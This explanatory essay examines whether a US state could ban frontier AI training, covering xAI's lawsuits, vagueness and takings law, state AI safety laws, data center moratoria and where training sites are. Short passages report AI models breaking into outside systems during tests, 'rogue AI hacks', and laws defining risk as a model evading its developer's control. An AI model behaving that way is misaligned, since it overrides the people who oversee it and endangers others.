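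xAI has since sued three states over AI laws. Its California case concerns AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law in March, in a decision quoted at length in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). He treated the required summary as commercial speech, which gets less protection, and wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility" of winning but not a likelihood. He also found nothing in the text to suggest that California wanted to influence what models say. An appeals court heard the case on November 18 and had published no decision ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. Its ruling may show how far a state can make developers talk about training, but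 AB 2013 doesn't stop anyone from training.

The Colorado suit came closer to the question. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* reported xAI's argument that developing a model is itself expressive. But Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* reported that xAI, the Justice Department and the state's attorney general jointly asked the court to suspend the case's deadlines because legislators might replace the law. A magistrate judge agreed to protect xAI from penalties in the meantime, without deciding the speech claim.

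In Minnesota, xAI is challenging a law that forbids companies from letting users create fake nude images of identifiable people. On September 4, Judge Donovan Frank declined to block the law, but he did not decide whether it violated the First Amendment (MLex, *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law*, 2026). He ruled against xAI mainly because it had waited almost three months to sue, which suggested that it faced no urgent harm. He also found that the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State" (quoted in Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban*, 2026).

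On October 2 a federal appeals court put Minnesota's AI nudification ban on hold while xAI appeals. The one-sentence order gave no reasons (Bot Mutiny, *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals*, 2026). Judges normally grant such an order only if they think the appeal has a fair chance, so this is a mild warning to states. But the law defines the forbidden tool by the pictures it makes, so a court could strike it down as a restriction on content without casting doubt on a limit that applies regardless of content.

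### Is there a right to do research?

No court appears to have recognized a constitutional right to conduct scientific experiments. For the Supreme Court to protect a right that the Constitution doesn't mention, the right must be deeply rooted in the country's history and tradition, and Mark and Scher find no right to technological innovation in that history. In *Meyer v. Nebraska* (1923), the justices listed the freedom "to acquire useful knowledge" among the liberties that due process protects, but the case was about teaching German to schoolchildren.

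Scientists have a right to discuss and publish their work, and courts have long given special weight to academic freedom. A law that forbade papers about training methods would face very strict review. A university that wanted to run a training job above the threshold would be in a weaker position, because the job is a physical activity that uses a lot of electricity. The state could strengthen its case by adding an exception for research, but a university's frontier model may be as dangerous as a company's.

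Federal appeals courts have overturned some research bans without relying on a right to do research. Several states made it a crime to experiment on tissue from aborted fetuses. The courts struck down Louisiana's law in 1986, Utah's in 1995 and Arizona's in 2000. They held that doctors could not tell where treatment or testing ended and an "experiment" began.

### Right-to-compute laws

Montana's Right to Compute Act, which Governor Greg Gianforte signed in April 2025, creates a protection that the federal Constitution probably doesn't provide. Any government action that restricts people's ability to own or use "computational resources" for lawful purposes must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". Computational resources include hardware, software, algorithms and machine learning. The act defines a compelling interest as one of the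 highest order in protecting the public that the government cannot achieve by less restrictive means. Its examples include fighting fraud, protecting people from harmful deepfakes, and stopping nuisances from data centers.

This is effectively strict scrutiny. Preventing mass death would count as a compelling interest, since the list of examples is not exhaustive. But Montana would have to show that a flat ban was necessary and that testing or permits would not be enough. The state might argue that training above the threshold is no longer a "lawful purpose" once the legislature has made it a crime. A court would probably reject that argument, because the act would then protect nothing that the government chose to forbid.

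The idea has spread beyond Montana. In 2025, New Hampshire legislators proposed adding a right to compute to the state constitution, and Ohio legislators introduced a right-to-compute bill. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts model laws for conservative state legislators, has published its own version.

A later legislature can repeal a statute like Montana's Right to Compute Act, or pass a training ban that says it applies despite the act, because one legislature cannot bind the next. In *Dorsey v. United States* (2012), the Supreme Court explained that Congress can exempt a new law from an older one, expressly or by clear implication, and state legislatures generally have the same freedom. Courts are reluctant to find an implied repeal, so a careful sponsor would name the act in the bill.

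The act is a more serious obstacle for other parts of government than for the legislature. A Montana county could not easily ban large training runs, and a governor could not hold them up through an agency as New York's governors did with fracking. A constitutional right would bind the legislature too. Amending New Hampshire's constitution requires three-fifths of each house and two-thirds of voters, and repealing the right later would take the same majorities.

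### Vague crimes and the word "superintelligence"

A criminal law violates due process if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if it lets police and prosecutors decide that for themselves. Developers already make this argument against AI laws. *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act*, from Mealey's, reports xAI's complaint that Colorado had not adequately defined terms such as "high-risk artificial intelligence system". In California, Bernal was not persuaded by xAI's claim that the word "dataset" was unclear, since the company had used it easily throughout its own complaint.

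A state that copied the Sanders–Casar bill's definition of superintelligence would have a harder time defending its ban. A developer could ask which humans the model must match, how many tasks make a broad range, and whether a model that beats most doctors at diagnosis but cannot run a small shop would qualify. The bill's other criterion, the ability to disempower humanity, is a clearer concept, but a prosecutor would have to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that a model had this ability, and nobody can safely test for it.

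A company also cannot know exactly what a model will be able to do until it has trained it, and by then the danger that the law aims to prevent already exists. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law because it made judges imagine the typical version of a crime and then estimate whether it posed a "serious potential risk" of injury. Scalia wrote that a standard such as "substantial risk" is generally acceptable when a court applies it to what a defendant actually did. A jury could perhaps apply such a standard to a finished model that experts had tested, but applying it to an unfinished one would involve much the same guesswork that Scalia criticized.

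A state could make its ban less vague with an intent requirement, such as a law against training a model for the purpose of creating superintelligence. The Supreme Court has accepted that such requirements reduce vagueness, and a company that had announced this goal would struggle to claim that it didn't understand the word. But companies would soon change how they describe their goals, and one that created superintelligence while aiming at something else would have committed no crime.

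A limit of 10^25 operations avoids most of these difficulties. In comments on a California policy report, the legal research institute LawAI described the ideal threshold as a "clear, measurable, and verifiable bar" and judged computing power the best available fit, though an imperfect one. Developers plan their computing in advance, so they would know before starting a run whether it was legal. A clear limit would not necessarily catch the most dangerous models, however.

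The example statute still needs a short rule on whether to count abandoned runs, later fine-tuning, and the computing that one model uses to generate training data for another. Without one, a developer could start from a model trained elsewhere and claim that only the additional operations count. The requirement that a violator act "knowingly" already protects a company that makes an honest mistake near the limit. A developer that planned a run of 10^27 operations could not use these borderline cases to challenge the statute as vague, since the Supreme Court held in *Humanitarian Law Project* that people whose conduct a law clearly covers cannot complain that it is vague for others.

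Campaigners could still use the word "superintelligence" in speeches and in the bill's title. Supporters of the 1994 federal gun ban campaigned against "assault weapons," a loose phrase, but Congress wrote a law that named particular guns and listed the features of others. Manufacturers responded by selling similar rifles without those features.

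## Would the state have to pay the companies it shut down?

A state that banned frontier AI training would probably owe nothing to a company whose data center was already running, because the company could still use the building and chips for other profitable work. It might owe money to a company that was still building when the ban passed, especially if the state had signed an agreement to attract the project.

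The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation, and the Fourteenth Amendment extends that rule to the states. A state that seizes land for a highway has to pay. A severe enough restriction on how owners use their property can also count as a taking, and the Woodwards claim New York's fracking ban does.

A state that lost a takings case would usually have to pay the company but could keep its law. In *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019), the Supreme Court said that courts generally have no reason to block a regulation if the property owner can sue for compensation afterward.

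### Breweries, bricks and gravel

Under the old rule, a state that stopped a harmful use of property owed the owner nothing. Peter Mugler therefore got no money when Kansas banned brewing and his brewery lost three-quarters of its value. Justice Harlan, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court, reasoned that people hold property on the understanding that they will not use it to injure the community. Kansas had not taken the brewery for itself, and Mugler could still sell it or use it for something lawful. Brewing had been legal when he built it, but that made no difference because the state had never promised to keep its law the same.

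The loss was larger in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hadacheck v. Sebastian* (1915). J. C. Hadacheck made bricks on about eight acres he bought in 1902, when the land lay outside Los Angeles. The city later annexed the area and made brickmaking there a crime. He said the land was worth about $800,000 for making bricks and at most $60,000 for anything else, a loss of more than 92 percent. The Court ruled against him, reasoning that an owner cannot hold back a growing city by pointing to past conditions. It left open whether the city could also have stopped him from digging clay on his land and making it into bricks elsewhere. The example statute doesn't go that far either, since it lets developers train elsewhere.

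*Goldblatt v. Hempstead* (1962, reprinted by FindLaw) concerned a sand and gravel pit on Long Island that had operated since 1927. The pit had become a 20-acre lake, 25 feet deep on average, with more than 2,200 homes and four schools nearby. In 1958 the town banned digging below the water table, which ended the business. The justices upheld the ban because the owners had the burden of proof and the record didn't show whether a deeper lake would be more dangerous or how much money the owners would lose. An AI company would be better prepared, but it would also have to show what its property was still worth.

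### Total losses and partial losses

*Pennsylvania Coal Co. v. Mahon* (1922) weakened the old rule. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that a regulation becomes a taking if it "goes too far", and courts have been trying to define that limit since.

The clearest answer is in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), which covers land that a regulation has left worthless. David Lucas paid $975,000 for two beachfront lots in 1986, planning to build houses like those next door. Two years later, to protect its beaches, South Carolina banned building there, and a trial judge found that the lots had lost all their value. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the majority that a regulation that ends all economically beneficial use of land is a taking, however good the reason for it. He thought the harmful-use rule was too easy to manipulate, since a legislature can describe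 nearly any restriction as preventing a harm.

Scalia made an exception for uses that the state's property or nuisance law already forbade. His example was a nuclear plant found to sit on an earthquake fault. The state could order the plant removed and owe the owner nothing, because the owner never had a right to run a reactor there. South Carolina could not show that its law had already forbidden houses on Lucas's lots, and it eventually bought the lots and resold them for construction.

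A state would be unwise to rely on the nuisance exception. Scalia wrote that a legislature cannot establish a nuisance merely by declaring one. He also took a long history of similar owners doing the same thing as a sign that the law allowed it, though he conceded that new knowledge could change that. Developers have trained frontier models openly for years, and no court appears to have called it a nuisance. That history weakens the comparison supporters of a ban would like to draw between a frontier training run and Scalia's example of a nuclear reactor on an earthquake fault.

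When a regulation takes away only part of a property's value, as most do, courts weigh three factors from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978): how much the regulation costs the owner, how far it upsets the expectations on which the owner invested, and the character of the government's action. The city had refused to allow an office tower above Grand Central Terminal, a protected landmark. The owners said this had wiped out their right to the air above the station. Justice William Brennan replied that courts look at the whole property. The terminal could go on earning money as it had for 65 years, and the owners could transfer their unused building rights to other sites nearby, so the city owed them nothing.

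### Coal under houses

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Keystone Bituminous Coal Assn. v. DeBenedictis* (1987) is closer to an AI ban because the state was preventing physical damage and the industry kept most of its business. When companies remove coal from under a town, the ground can sink, crack houses and drain wells. Pennsylvania generally required them to leave half the coal beneath homes, public buildings and cemeteries. The Court upheld the law, although Holmes had found in the 1922 case that a very similar Pennsylvania law went too far. Legal Planet's *Reflections on a Century of “Regulatory Takings” Law* (2022) observes that in one sense Justice Louis Brandeis's 1922 dissent prevailed 65 years later.

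The justices upheld the new law five to four. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that the earlier law had mainly protected private homeowners, while this one served the public's interest in safety, water and land. The companies had to leave 27 million tons in the ground, less than 2 percent of their coal, and never claimed that any mine had become unprofitable.

The coal companies argued that those 27 million tons were a separate piece of property that the state had taken completely. They also noted that Pennsylvania treats the right to undermine the surface as a distinct interest in land that people can buy and sell. Stevens rejected both arguments because a company's coal and its mining rights have to be judged together. An AI company would get the same answer if it claimed that its right to train frontier models was a separate piece of property that the state had destroyed.

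### A data center that may no longer train

Suppose a developer owns a data center worth $10 billion, including $7 billion of chips. After the example statute takes effect, the developer can use the site only to run existing models, train smaller ones, or rent out computers by the hour. Suppose these uses earn less, so a buyer would now pay only $7 billion for the data center. These figures are invented, but they illustrate the kind of claim a court would see.

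A $3 billion loss would be 30 percent of the property's value. Mugler lost 75 percent and Hadacheck more than 92 percent, and neither was compensated. The percentage would be higher at a remote site chosen for cheap power, or with equipment that is useful for little besides large training runs. Even then, the loss would be far from total, because chips have a resale market.

The developer could say it built the site expecting to train models there, which was legal at the time. The state would answer that anyone who invested after the industry's own leaders gave their public warning in 2023 should have expected regulation. This answer is good but incomplete, because an investor could expect safety rules without expecting a ban.

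The character of the law would be the developer's best point, because the ban would burden a few companies heavily for everyone else's benefit. Justice William Rehnquist made that complaint in his *Penn Central* dissent, where he objected that New York had singled out about 400 of more than a million buildings. If all New Yorkers had shared the cost of preserving the station, he wrote, each would have paid cents per year. But even Rehnquist accepted that the government need not pay when it forbids a use that endangers others. A ban meant to prevent mass deaths fits that description much better than a rule protecting landmarks. The developer could reply that the danger from AI is unproven, but the danger from the gravel pit was also unproven.

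### Chips are not land

The rule for total losses probably does not cover chips. Scalia wrote in *Lucas* that owners of personal property (movable things rather than land) should know that a new regulation might make it worthless, because states have traditionally had so much control over commerce. He cited a ban on selling eagle feathers.

Lower courts have applied this to much harsher laws than the example statute. In 1999 South Carolina outlawed video gambling machines, and the owners had to give them up. In *Holliday Amusement Company of Charleston v. South Carolina* (2007), a machine operator said the law had destroyed his business, but the federal appeals court for the region, the Fourth Circuit, ruled that the state owed him nothing. It gave little weight to his expectations because gambling has always been heavily regulated. AI training has not been heavily regulated, so a developer's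 expectations deserve more weight.

The Fourth Circuit's *Maryland Shall Issue, Inc. v. Lawrence Hogan* (2020) concerned a Maryland law that made it a crime to own devices that make guns fire faster. The law's exception for existing owners never worked because the federal agency that was supposed to approve applications had no authority to do so. Two of the three judges held that the total-loss rule protects only land, and the owners had not asked the court to apply the *Penn Central* factors. The Federalist Society's *Fourth Circuit (Over Dissent): No Taking When Maryland Outlawed "Rapid Fire Trigger* discusses the third judge's view that banning possession was a taking. The example statute would probably survive even under his view, because companies could keep their chips and use them. These decisions also bind the federal courts in Virginia, which has the largest cluster of data centers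 in the country.

Other judges have been less sure that the total-loss rule applies only to land. *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser, 2026) describes *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, in which a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that forced tobacco companies to disclose their ingredients. One judge in the majority thought the law wiped out the companies' trade secrets. Another thought the total-loss rule covered only land but found a taking under the *Penn Central* factors.

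Trade secrets are the main legal protection for model weights and training methods, so AI companies have started to bring takings claims over them. xAI's suit over California's training data law included one, but the judge found that the required disclosures didn't threaten any secret. A flat ban on training would avoid this problem because it requires no disclosure, but a permit system might raise it if officials published the safety evidence developers submitted.

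### Promises the state signed

States compete for data centers by offering tax breaks. A company that had relied on one would have a stronger claim to compensation than the owner of a finished site, because the state would have encouraged it to spend the money, and its building might be half complete with no other likely tenant.

Many states also give builders a vested right to finish a project under the old rules. According to the law firm Vorys, builders in some places get this right when they file a complete permit application, while other places require an approval and substantial spending in good faith. A vested right would be of limited use against the example statute, which lets a company finish its building and restricts only what happens on the computers inside.

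The Constitution separately bars states from passing laws that impair the obligation of contracts. Courts give states wide leeway to override contracts between private parties. In *Keystone*, landowners had agreed generations earlier not to claim damages if mining sank their land, and Pennsylvania made the coal companies pay anyway. Justice Stevens deferred to the legislature because the state was not a party to those agreements. A developer's lease on a data center would get no more protection.

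Judges are more suspicious when a state changes its own contracts. New Jersey and New York had promised port authority bondholders that they would limit the authority's spending on passenger trains, but later repealed the promise. In *United States Trust Co. v. New Jersey* (1977), the Supreme Court struck down New Jersey's repeal, reasoning that a state has an interest in escaping its own debts.

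However, a state cannot contract away its power to protect the public. *Mugler* cites the cases of a Mississippi lottery company that lost its business when the state outlawed lotteries, even though it had paid for its charter, and an Illinois fertilizer company whose charter did not stop a village from banning its foul-smelling trade. If a governor signed an agreement promising never to restrict AI training, a court would probably refuse to enforce the agreement against a safety law. A promise of lower taxes is different, because the state can ban training and still keep that promise.

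The tax break may be worth little once training is illegal. Suppose a state with a 6 percent sales tax exempted a company's $5 billion chip order, saving it $300 million. If the company canceled the order because of the ban, it would owe no tax, so losing the exemption would cost it nothing. Its loss would be the money it had already spent on the site and couldn't recover. If it had spent $2 billion on a building that it could now sell for $1.2 billion, it would lose $800 million.

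To recover its losses from a ban, a company with a state tax-incentive agreement would have to show that the state had promised more than a tax rate. Its best precedent would be *United States v. Winstar* (1996). Federal regulators had persuaded healthy savings banks to take over failing ones by promising favorable accounting rules, which Congress then abolished. The Supreme Court held that Congress was free to change the rules but that the government had to pay damages for breaking its promise. The company's agreement would resemble those in *Winstar* if it named frontier training as the purpose of the project and said who would bear the cost of a change in the law, but not if it only traded tax relief for investment and jobs. Even under an agreement of the latter kind, the company would have a strong defense against repaying earlier tax breaks if the ban made it miss its job targets.

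A written promise would also help a company's takings claim. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), as Musser recounts, a pesticide company had a claim over the government's use of its data for a period when a statute promised secrecy. Mugler had no such assurance from Kansas. A tax break available to any company under a general statute is weaker evidence of a promise, because courts presume that legislatures do not mean to bind their successors. States withdraw such offers fairly often. McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* mentions recent freezes in Arizona, Illinois and Ohio.

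### At once or in stages

Legislators could reduce these claims by choosing carefully when the ban begins and whom it covers. A ban that took effect overnight would interrupt training runs in progress. A developer could copy its unfinished model to another state and continue there, so it would lose time and pay to move but would not lose the whole run. Letting companies finish runs that began before the bill was introduced would avoid even those losses, but it would also allow some of the models the ban is meant to prevent.

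A delay of two or three years before a training ban took effect would let companies earn back much of what they had paid for chips, which lose value quickly. Kansas gave its brewers about six months between the vote and the statute, and South Carolina gave the owners of gambling machines about a year. The machine owners sued anyway, shortly before the deadline, and the South Carolina Supreme Court ruled against them. But a long delay would give every developer in the state a reason to train as much as possible before the deadline, and it would make the state's warnings of an urgent danger harder to believe.

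Applying the ban only to future data centers would nearly eliminate takings claims. This would suit a state with no frontier training, but in a state that already had several large sites, it would leave the danger in place and protect the companies there from new competition.

Even a temporary ban could require the state to pay compensation. Columbia Law School's *Local Moratoria Against Data Center Construction* notes that the Supreme Court judges temporary bans on land use case by case, following *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), and repealing a law does not cancel what the government owes for the time it was in force. The threat of a large claim can matter even if no court rules on it. Hill County, Texas, paused data center construction this year, and a company with rights to buy 800 acres sued. K&L Gates' *Machines Fight Back* (2026) describes the suit as a $100 million takings-based claim. By June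 10 the county had repealed the pause, according to K&L Gates' *Facing a Federal Lawsuit Hill County Repeals Blanket Pause on Data Center* (2026). That pause stopped owners from building on their land, so it was easier to challenge than a ban on one use of a finished building.

A state government can afford to litigate longer than a rural county, and it can prepare for losing. Musser points out that the Massachusetts tobacco law fell entirely because it offered companies no way to claim compensation, while the pesticide law in *Monsanto* survived because it sent disputes over payment to arbitration first. A training ban could include a similar procedure for companies that had spent money on a site in the state before the bill was introduced and could not recover it by selling or reusing the property.

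## What have states done so far, and how much training could one state stop?

No state has banned frontier AI training, and no state legislature appears to have voted on a ban. California, New York and Illinois require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York has paused some permits for large new data centers. A state that passed the example statute could disrupt a company that depended on a site there, but it would probably stop little training overall, because the biggest developers have computers in several states and can reassign work among them.

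### Rules against unreasonable risk

The closest legislatures have come to banning a model is a rule against releasing one that is too dangerous. California's legislature passed such a rule in 2024 as part of SB 1047, which covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol, protect the model from theft and make sure it could shut the model down. The developer could not have released the model, or used it for much besides training and testing, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Critical harms included a mass-casualty weapon and a cyberattack that did at least $500 million in damage.

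SB 1047 would still have let a company train a dangerous model and keep it for testing. Supporters of a training ban worry about that stage too, because the Claude models that broke into outside systems did so during tests. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that rules based on a model's size and cost could give the public a false sense of security because smaller models might be just as dangerous.

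New York's legislature passed a similar rule in June 2025 in the RAISE Act. It barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model if that would create an unreasonable risk of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to rewrite it. The rewrite dropped the rule and took most of its structure from a milder California law. Steptoe's *2026 State Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists both the original bill and the rewrite as enacted, so a reader who looks up only the original will misunderstand what New York requires.

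### The disclosure laws

That milder law was SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that technology industry lobbying had weakened it. Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, becoming the first state to require yearly outside audits, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*.

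The three laws are close copies of one another. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), they define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations and place the heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and file a report before deploying a new frontier model. In Illinois, they must also tell the state about a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or 24 if people are in imminent danger. Fines there reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Audits in Illinois begin in 2028. California chose this year to certify independent auditors, with a registry due by January 1, 2029 (de Boer, *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*).

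None of these laws stops anyone from training a model, but some of their wording would help a state that wanted to. All three define catastrophic risk to include the risk that a model evades its developer's control and contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. They cover risks from a model's development and storage as well as its use. Three legislatures have therefore already rejected the argument that training is harmless until someone deploys the model.

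The laws may also produce the evidence a state would need under the stricter tests in Texas or under *O'Brien*. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026) describes a dilemma in which acting early may lock in bad policy and waiting may leave people exposed, and says that SB 53 is meant to ease it by generating information about risks. It is uncertain how much information the law will generate. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho 2026) reports that the law did not apply to a hack involving OpenAI. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both California bills, called the choice of a narrower law a mistake.

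Lawyers disagree about whether these laws amount to a patchwork. Levi and colleagues use that word, while Davis Wright Tremaine argues that three laws this similar have become a national standard in practice, because developers release their models everywhere. The example statute could not become a national standard that way, because a company could obey it by training elsewhere.

California and Illinois also forbid their cities and counties to regulate frontier models. A city there could not ban frontier training the way Cambridge banned nerve gas testing, so any ban would have to come from the state.

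### Tennessee's chatbot bill

Only one state bill would have made a kind of AI training a serious crime, and it had little to do with preventing catastrophe. The Tennessee General Assembly's *Senate Bill 1493* (2026), introduced in December 2025, made it a felony to knowingly train AI to do any of eight things. Some were plainly harmful, such as encouraging suicide or homicide. Others were things ordinary chatbots do routinely, including providing emotional support "through open-ended conversations with a user" and simulating a human being.

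The bill made the offense a Class A felony, the same class as second-degree murder in Tennessee, with a minimum sentence of 15 years. A person harmed by such a chatbot could have sued for $150,000 without proving a loss. A court could have ordered the company to retrain the system and to turn it off until the problem was fixed.

The bill's coverage did not depend on a model's size. It might still have covered one of the largest training operations in the world, because xAI trains its models in Memphis and its Grok chatbot offers companion characters. A court would probably have reviewed the bill much more strictly than the example statute, because the bill defined the crime by the content of a model's conversations with people.

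Legislators replaced the bill's entire text with an order for a study. According to FastDemocracy, both chambers passed the new version on April 23 and it became law on May 22, with a report due by January 31, 2027. TACIR, the state commission doing the study, will examine how the risks arise and which remedies are feasible, according to its *Research Plan* (2026). A separate bill that would have required developers to write safety plans failed in the same session.

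Ballot measures have gone no further. A California initiative to create an independent AI Safety Commission with regulatory power did not qualify for the November 2026 ballot, according to Ballotpedia's *California Establish AI Safety Commission Initiative (2026)*. The only proposed outright ban on superintelligence appears to be the Sanders–Casar bill in Congress.

### New York's pause on data centers

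On July 14, 2026, Governor Hochul signed Executive Order 62, which made New York the first state to pause permits for large data centers. Under the order, the Department of Environmental Conservation, the agency that once froze fracking, must hold all applications for discretionary permits to build or expand a data center that can draw 50 megawatts or more. Applications that the department had already declared complete can proceed.

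New York's stated reasons for its data center moratorium are electricity, water, air quality and noise. Companies had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of data centers to the state's grid, more than 8 of them in 2025, according to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026). Four very large data centers were operating in the state and 39 more had applications pending, according to Inside Climate News' *New York Becomes First State in the Nation to Pause New Hyperscale*.

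Hochul could impose the pause without the legislature because data centers need environmental permits, even though training does not. The pause lasts until the Department of Public Service finishes an environmental study. Hochul said it would last up to a year, but the order sets no deadline, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause*. New York's fracking moratorium also depended on a study without a deadline, which took nearly seven years.

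New York's legislature had wanted more than Hochul's order. On June 4 it passed a one-year moratorium on data centers of 20 megawatts or more, but she issued her order instead of acting on the bill. Maine's legislature approved a moratorium in April, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. About a dozen states considered similar measures this year. Opposition to data centers crosses party lines, and nearly three-quarters of Americans told Gallup they would not want one built near them. In August, Texas froze grid approvals, which affects sites still waiting for power but not computers that are already running.

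The New York order would do little to prevent frontier training, even within New York. It does not limit training at the four existing sites, and it restricts new data centers whether they are meant for AI or streaming video. Projects that need only local permits or routine state permits can go ahead. The order also exempts sites used primarily for research, education, manufacturing or medical care. A company could argue that a building devoted to developing new models is a research facility, although the order's examples, quantum computing and biomedical research, suggest that its drafters meant other kinds of research.

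The size limit is also far too high to block a large training run. Suppose, as before, that a chip sustains 10^15 operations a second and needs 2 kilowatts, including cooling and supporting equipment. A 49-megawatt data center, just under the limit, could power 24,500 of these chips, which would reach the example statute's 10^25 operations in less than five days and 10^26 in about seven weeks. Under the legislature's 20-megawatt version, a site could have reached 10^25 in twelve days.

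Because the order restricts construction for reasons other than AI safety, it is less exposed to federal preemption than a training ban. But the governor may not have had the authority to issue it, and Davis Wright Tremaine also asks whether developers who have already invested heavily have vested rights to continue.

### Where the largest training sites are

Few of the largest training sites are in the states with AI safety laws. In late 2025 the research group Epoch AI, which tracks construction through satellite images and permits, expected five American sites to reach about a gigawatt of power during 2026:

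| Main user | Site | State |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | New Carlisle | Indiana |
| xAI | Memphis | Tennessee |
| Microsoft | Fayetteville | Georgia |
| Meta | New Albany | Ohio |
| OpenAI | Abilene | Texas |

Each of these states would host about a fifth of the group's capacity. Its share of all American capacity would be smaller, because there are other large sites, such as Microsoft's in Wisconsin and Meta's in Louisiana, and many medium-sized ones. Texas might be an exception, since several companies are building there. Epoch AI also estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's known AI supercomputers, so a state with a fifth of the American total would have about 15 percent of the world's. These figures measure computing power, and companies rarely disclose which site trained which model, so outsiders cannot say exactly how much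 training takes place in a state.

A state's total data center capacity can be a poor guide to how much frontier training a ban there would affect. Virginia had 11,275 megawatts in operation at the end of 2025, about 17 times as much as the New York and New Jersey market, according to figures that Inside Climate News cites. But much of Virginia's capacity runs websites, business software and finished AI models, so a ban on frontier training would affect far less than the total. A ban in Indiana, which has a much smaller industry, might affect more training than one in Virginia.

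### What counts as training in the state

A training run can involve several states. Engineers in San Francisco may start and supervise a run on chips in Texas for a company incorporated in Delaware. The example statute would apply to that run only if Texas had enacted it, because the chips are there.

Enforcement would be easier against the company than against its engineers. Texas could fine the company, and a judge could order the data center to stop. Arresting an engineer who had never set foot in Texas would be much harder. The Constitution requires states to hand over fugitives, but the Supreme Court held in *Hyatt v. Corkran* (1903) that a person who was not in the state at the time of the crime is not a fugitive from it. The engineer's home state could still choose to extradite, but in 2025 New York refused to extradite a doctor whom Louisiana had charged with prescribing abortion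 pills by mail.

Many of the engineers work in California, so the state could instead make it a crime to direct a large training run from within its borders, wherever the chips were. This law would reach far more training than a ban on local computers, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there. It would still punish something that people do in California, but a developer would say that its real target was computers in Texas and Indiana. The developer's claim under the dormant Commerce Clause would be stronger than any claim against the example statute. A company could also easily avoid the law by moving a few dozen people to an office in Reno, although many of them might not want to go.

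A company's state of incorporation has some influence too. In October 2025 the attorneys general of Delaware and California attached safety conditions to OpenAI's restructuring. They had that power because a nonprofit controlled the company, and they don't have the same power over an ordinary business. A business can also reincorporate elsewhere, as SpaceX did in 2024 when it moved from Delaware to Texas.

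Splitting a run between sites is a more serious problem, because developers already do it. Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model across several data centers, OpenAI did the same with GPT-4.5, and Microsoft has linked its Georgia and Wisconsin sites so they can work on one model. Reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards a model for completing tasks, is especially easy to spread out, because much of the computation is the model attempting practice problems. Separate groups of computers can run these attempts and send back only the results.

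Under the example statute, a company could divide a run of 2.4 × 10^25 operations among three states. Each would host 0.8 × 10^25, which is below the limit, so the run would be legal even if all three states had passed the ban. A legislature could prevent this by counting every operation in a run if any part of it takes place in the state. That would probably be constitutional after *Ross*, because the state would punish only work done inside its borders and would count the rest only to decide whether the run was too large. Prosecutors would need the company's records to prove the total, so the law should require data center owners to keep them.

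xAI's operations show how little a border can matter. Its Memphis site is only a few miles from Mississippi. The company has put gas turbines on the Mississippi side to generate power and announced a data center there as well. If Tennessee banned frontier training, xAI could concentrate on the other side of the line.

### Moving the work

A company could easily move an unfinished model to another state. If a saved copy takes up 20 terabytes, a connection that carries 100 gigabits a second would transfer it in about 27 minutes. Finding enough chips and electricity in the new state would be harder, because a new gigawatt site generally takes more than a year to build. If every suitable data center were already full of training runs, a ban in one state would cause a real delay.

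But developers also use their computers to run finished models for customers and carry out many smaller experiments, which the example statute would allow. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, and that the final training runs of the models it released accounted for a small part of that. A company with sites in several states could respond to a ban by serving its customers from the state with the ban and using the capacity this freed elsewhere for training.

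As a simplified example, suppose the country has 100 units of AI computing capacity, and companies want to use 40 of them for training runs above the limit and can move work freely between sites.

| Capacity in states with a ban | Capacity left for large training runs | Large-scale training lost |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | None |
| 60 | 40 | None |
| 70 | 30 | A quarter |
| 80 | 20 | Half |

In this example, a ban in a single state with a fifth of the country's capacity would not reduce training at all. Bans begin to reduce it only when they cover more than 60 units. In practice, companies cannot move their work freely, because they have long contracts for particular sites and some chips are better at training than at serving customers. The largest runs also need many chips in one place, so losing a gigawatt site would disrupt training more than the site's share of total capacity implies.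 A developer that relied on one big site could lose months. The table therefore understates the immediate effect of a ban and is closer to the effect after a year or two, by which time companies would also have built new sites in states without a ban.

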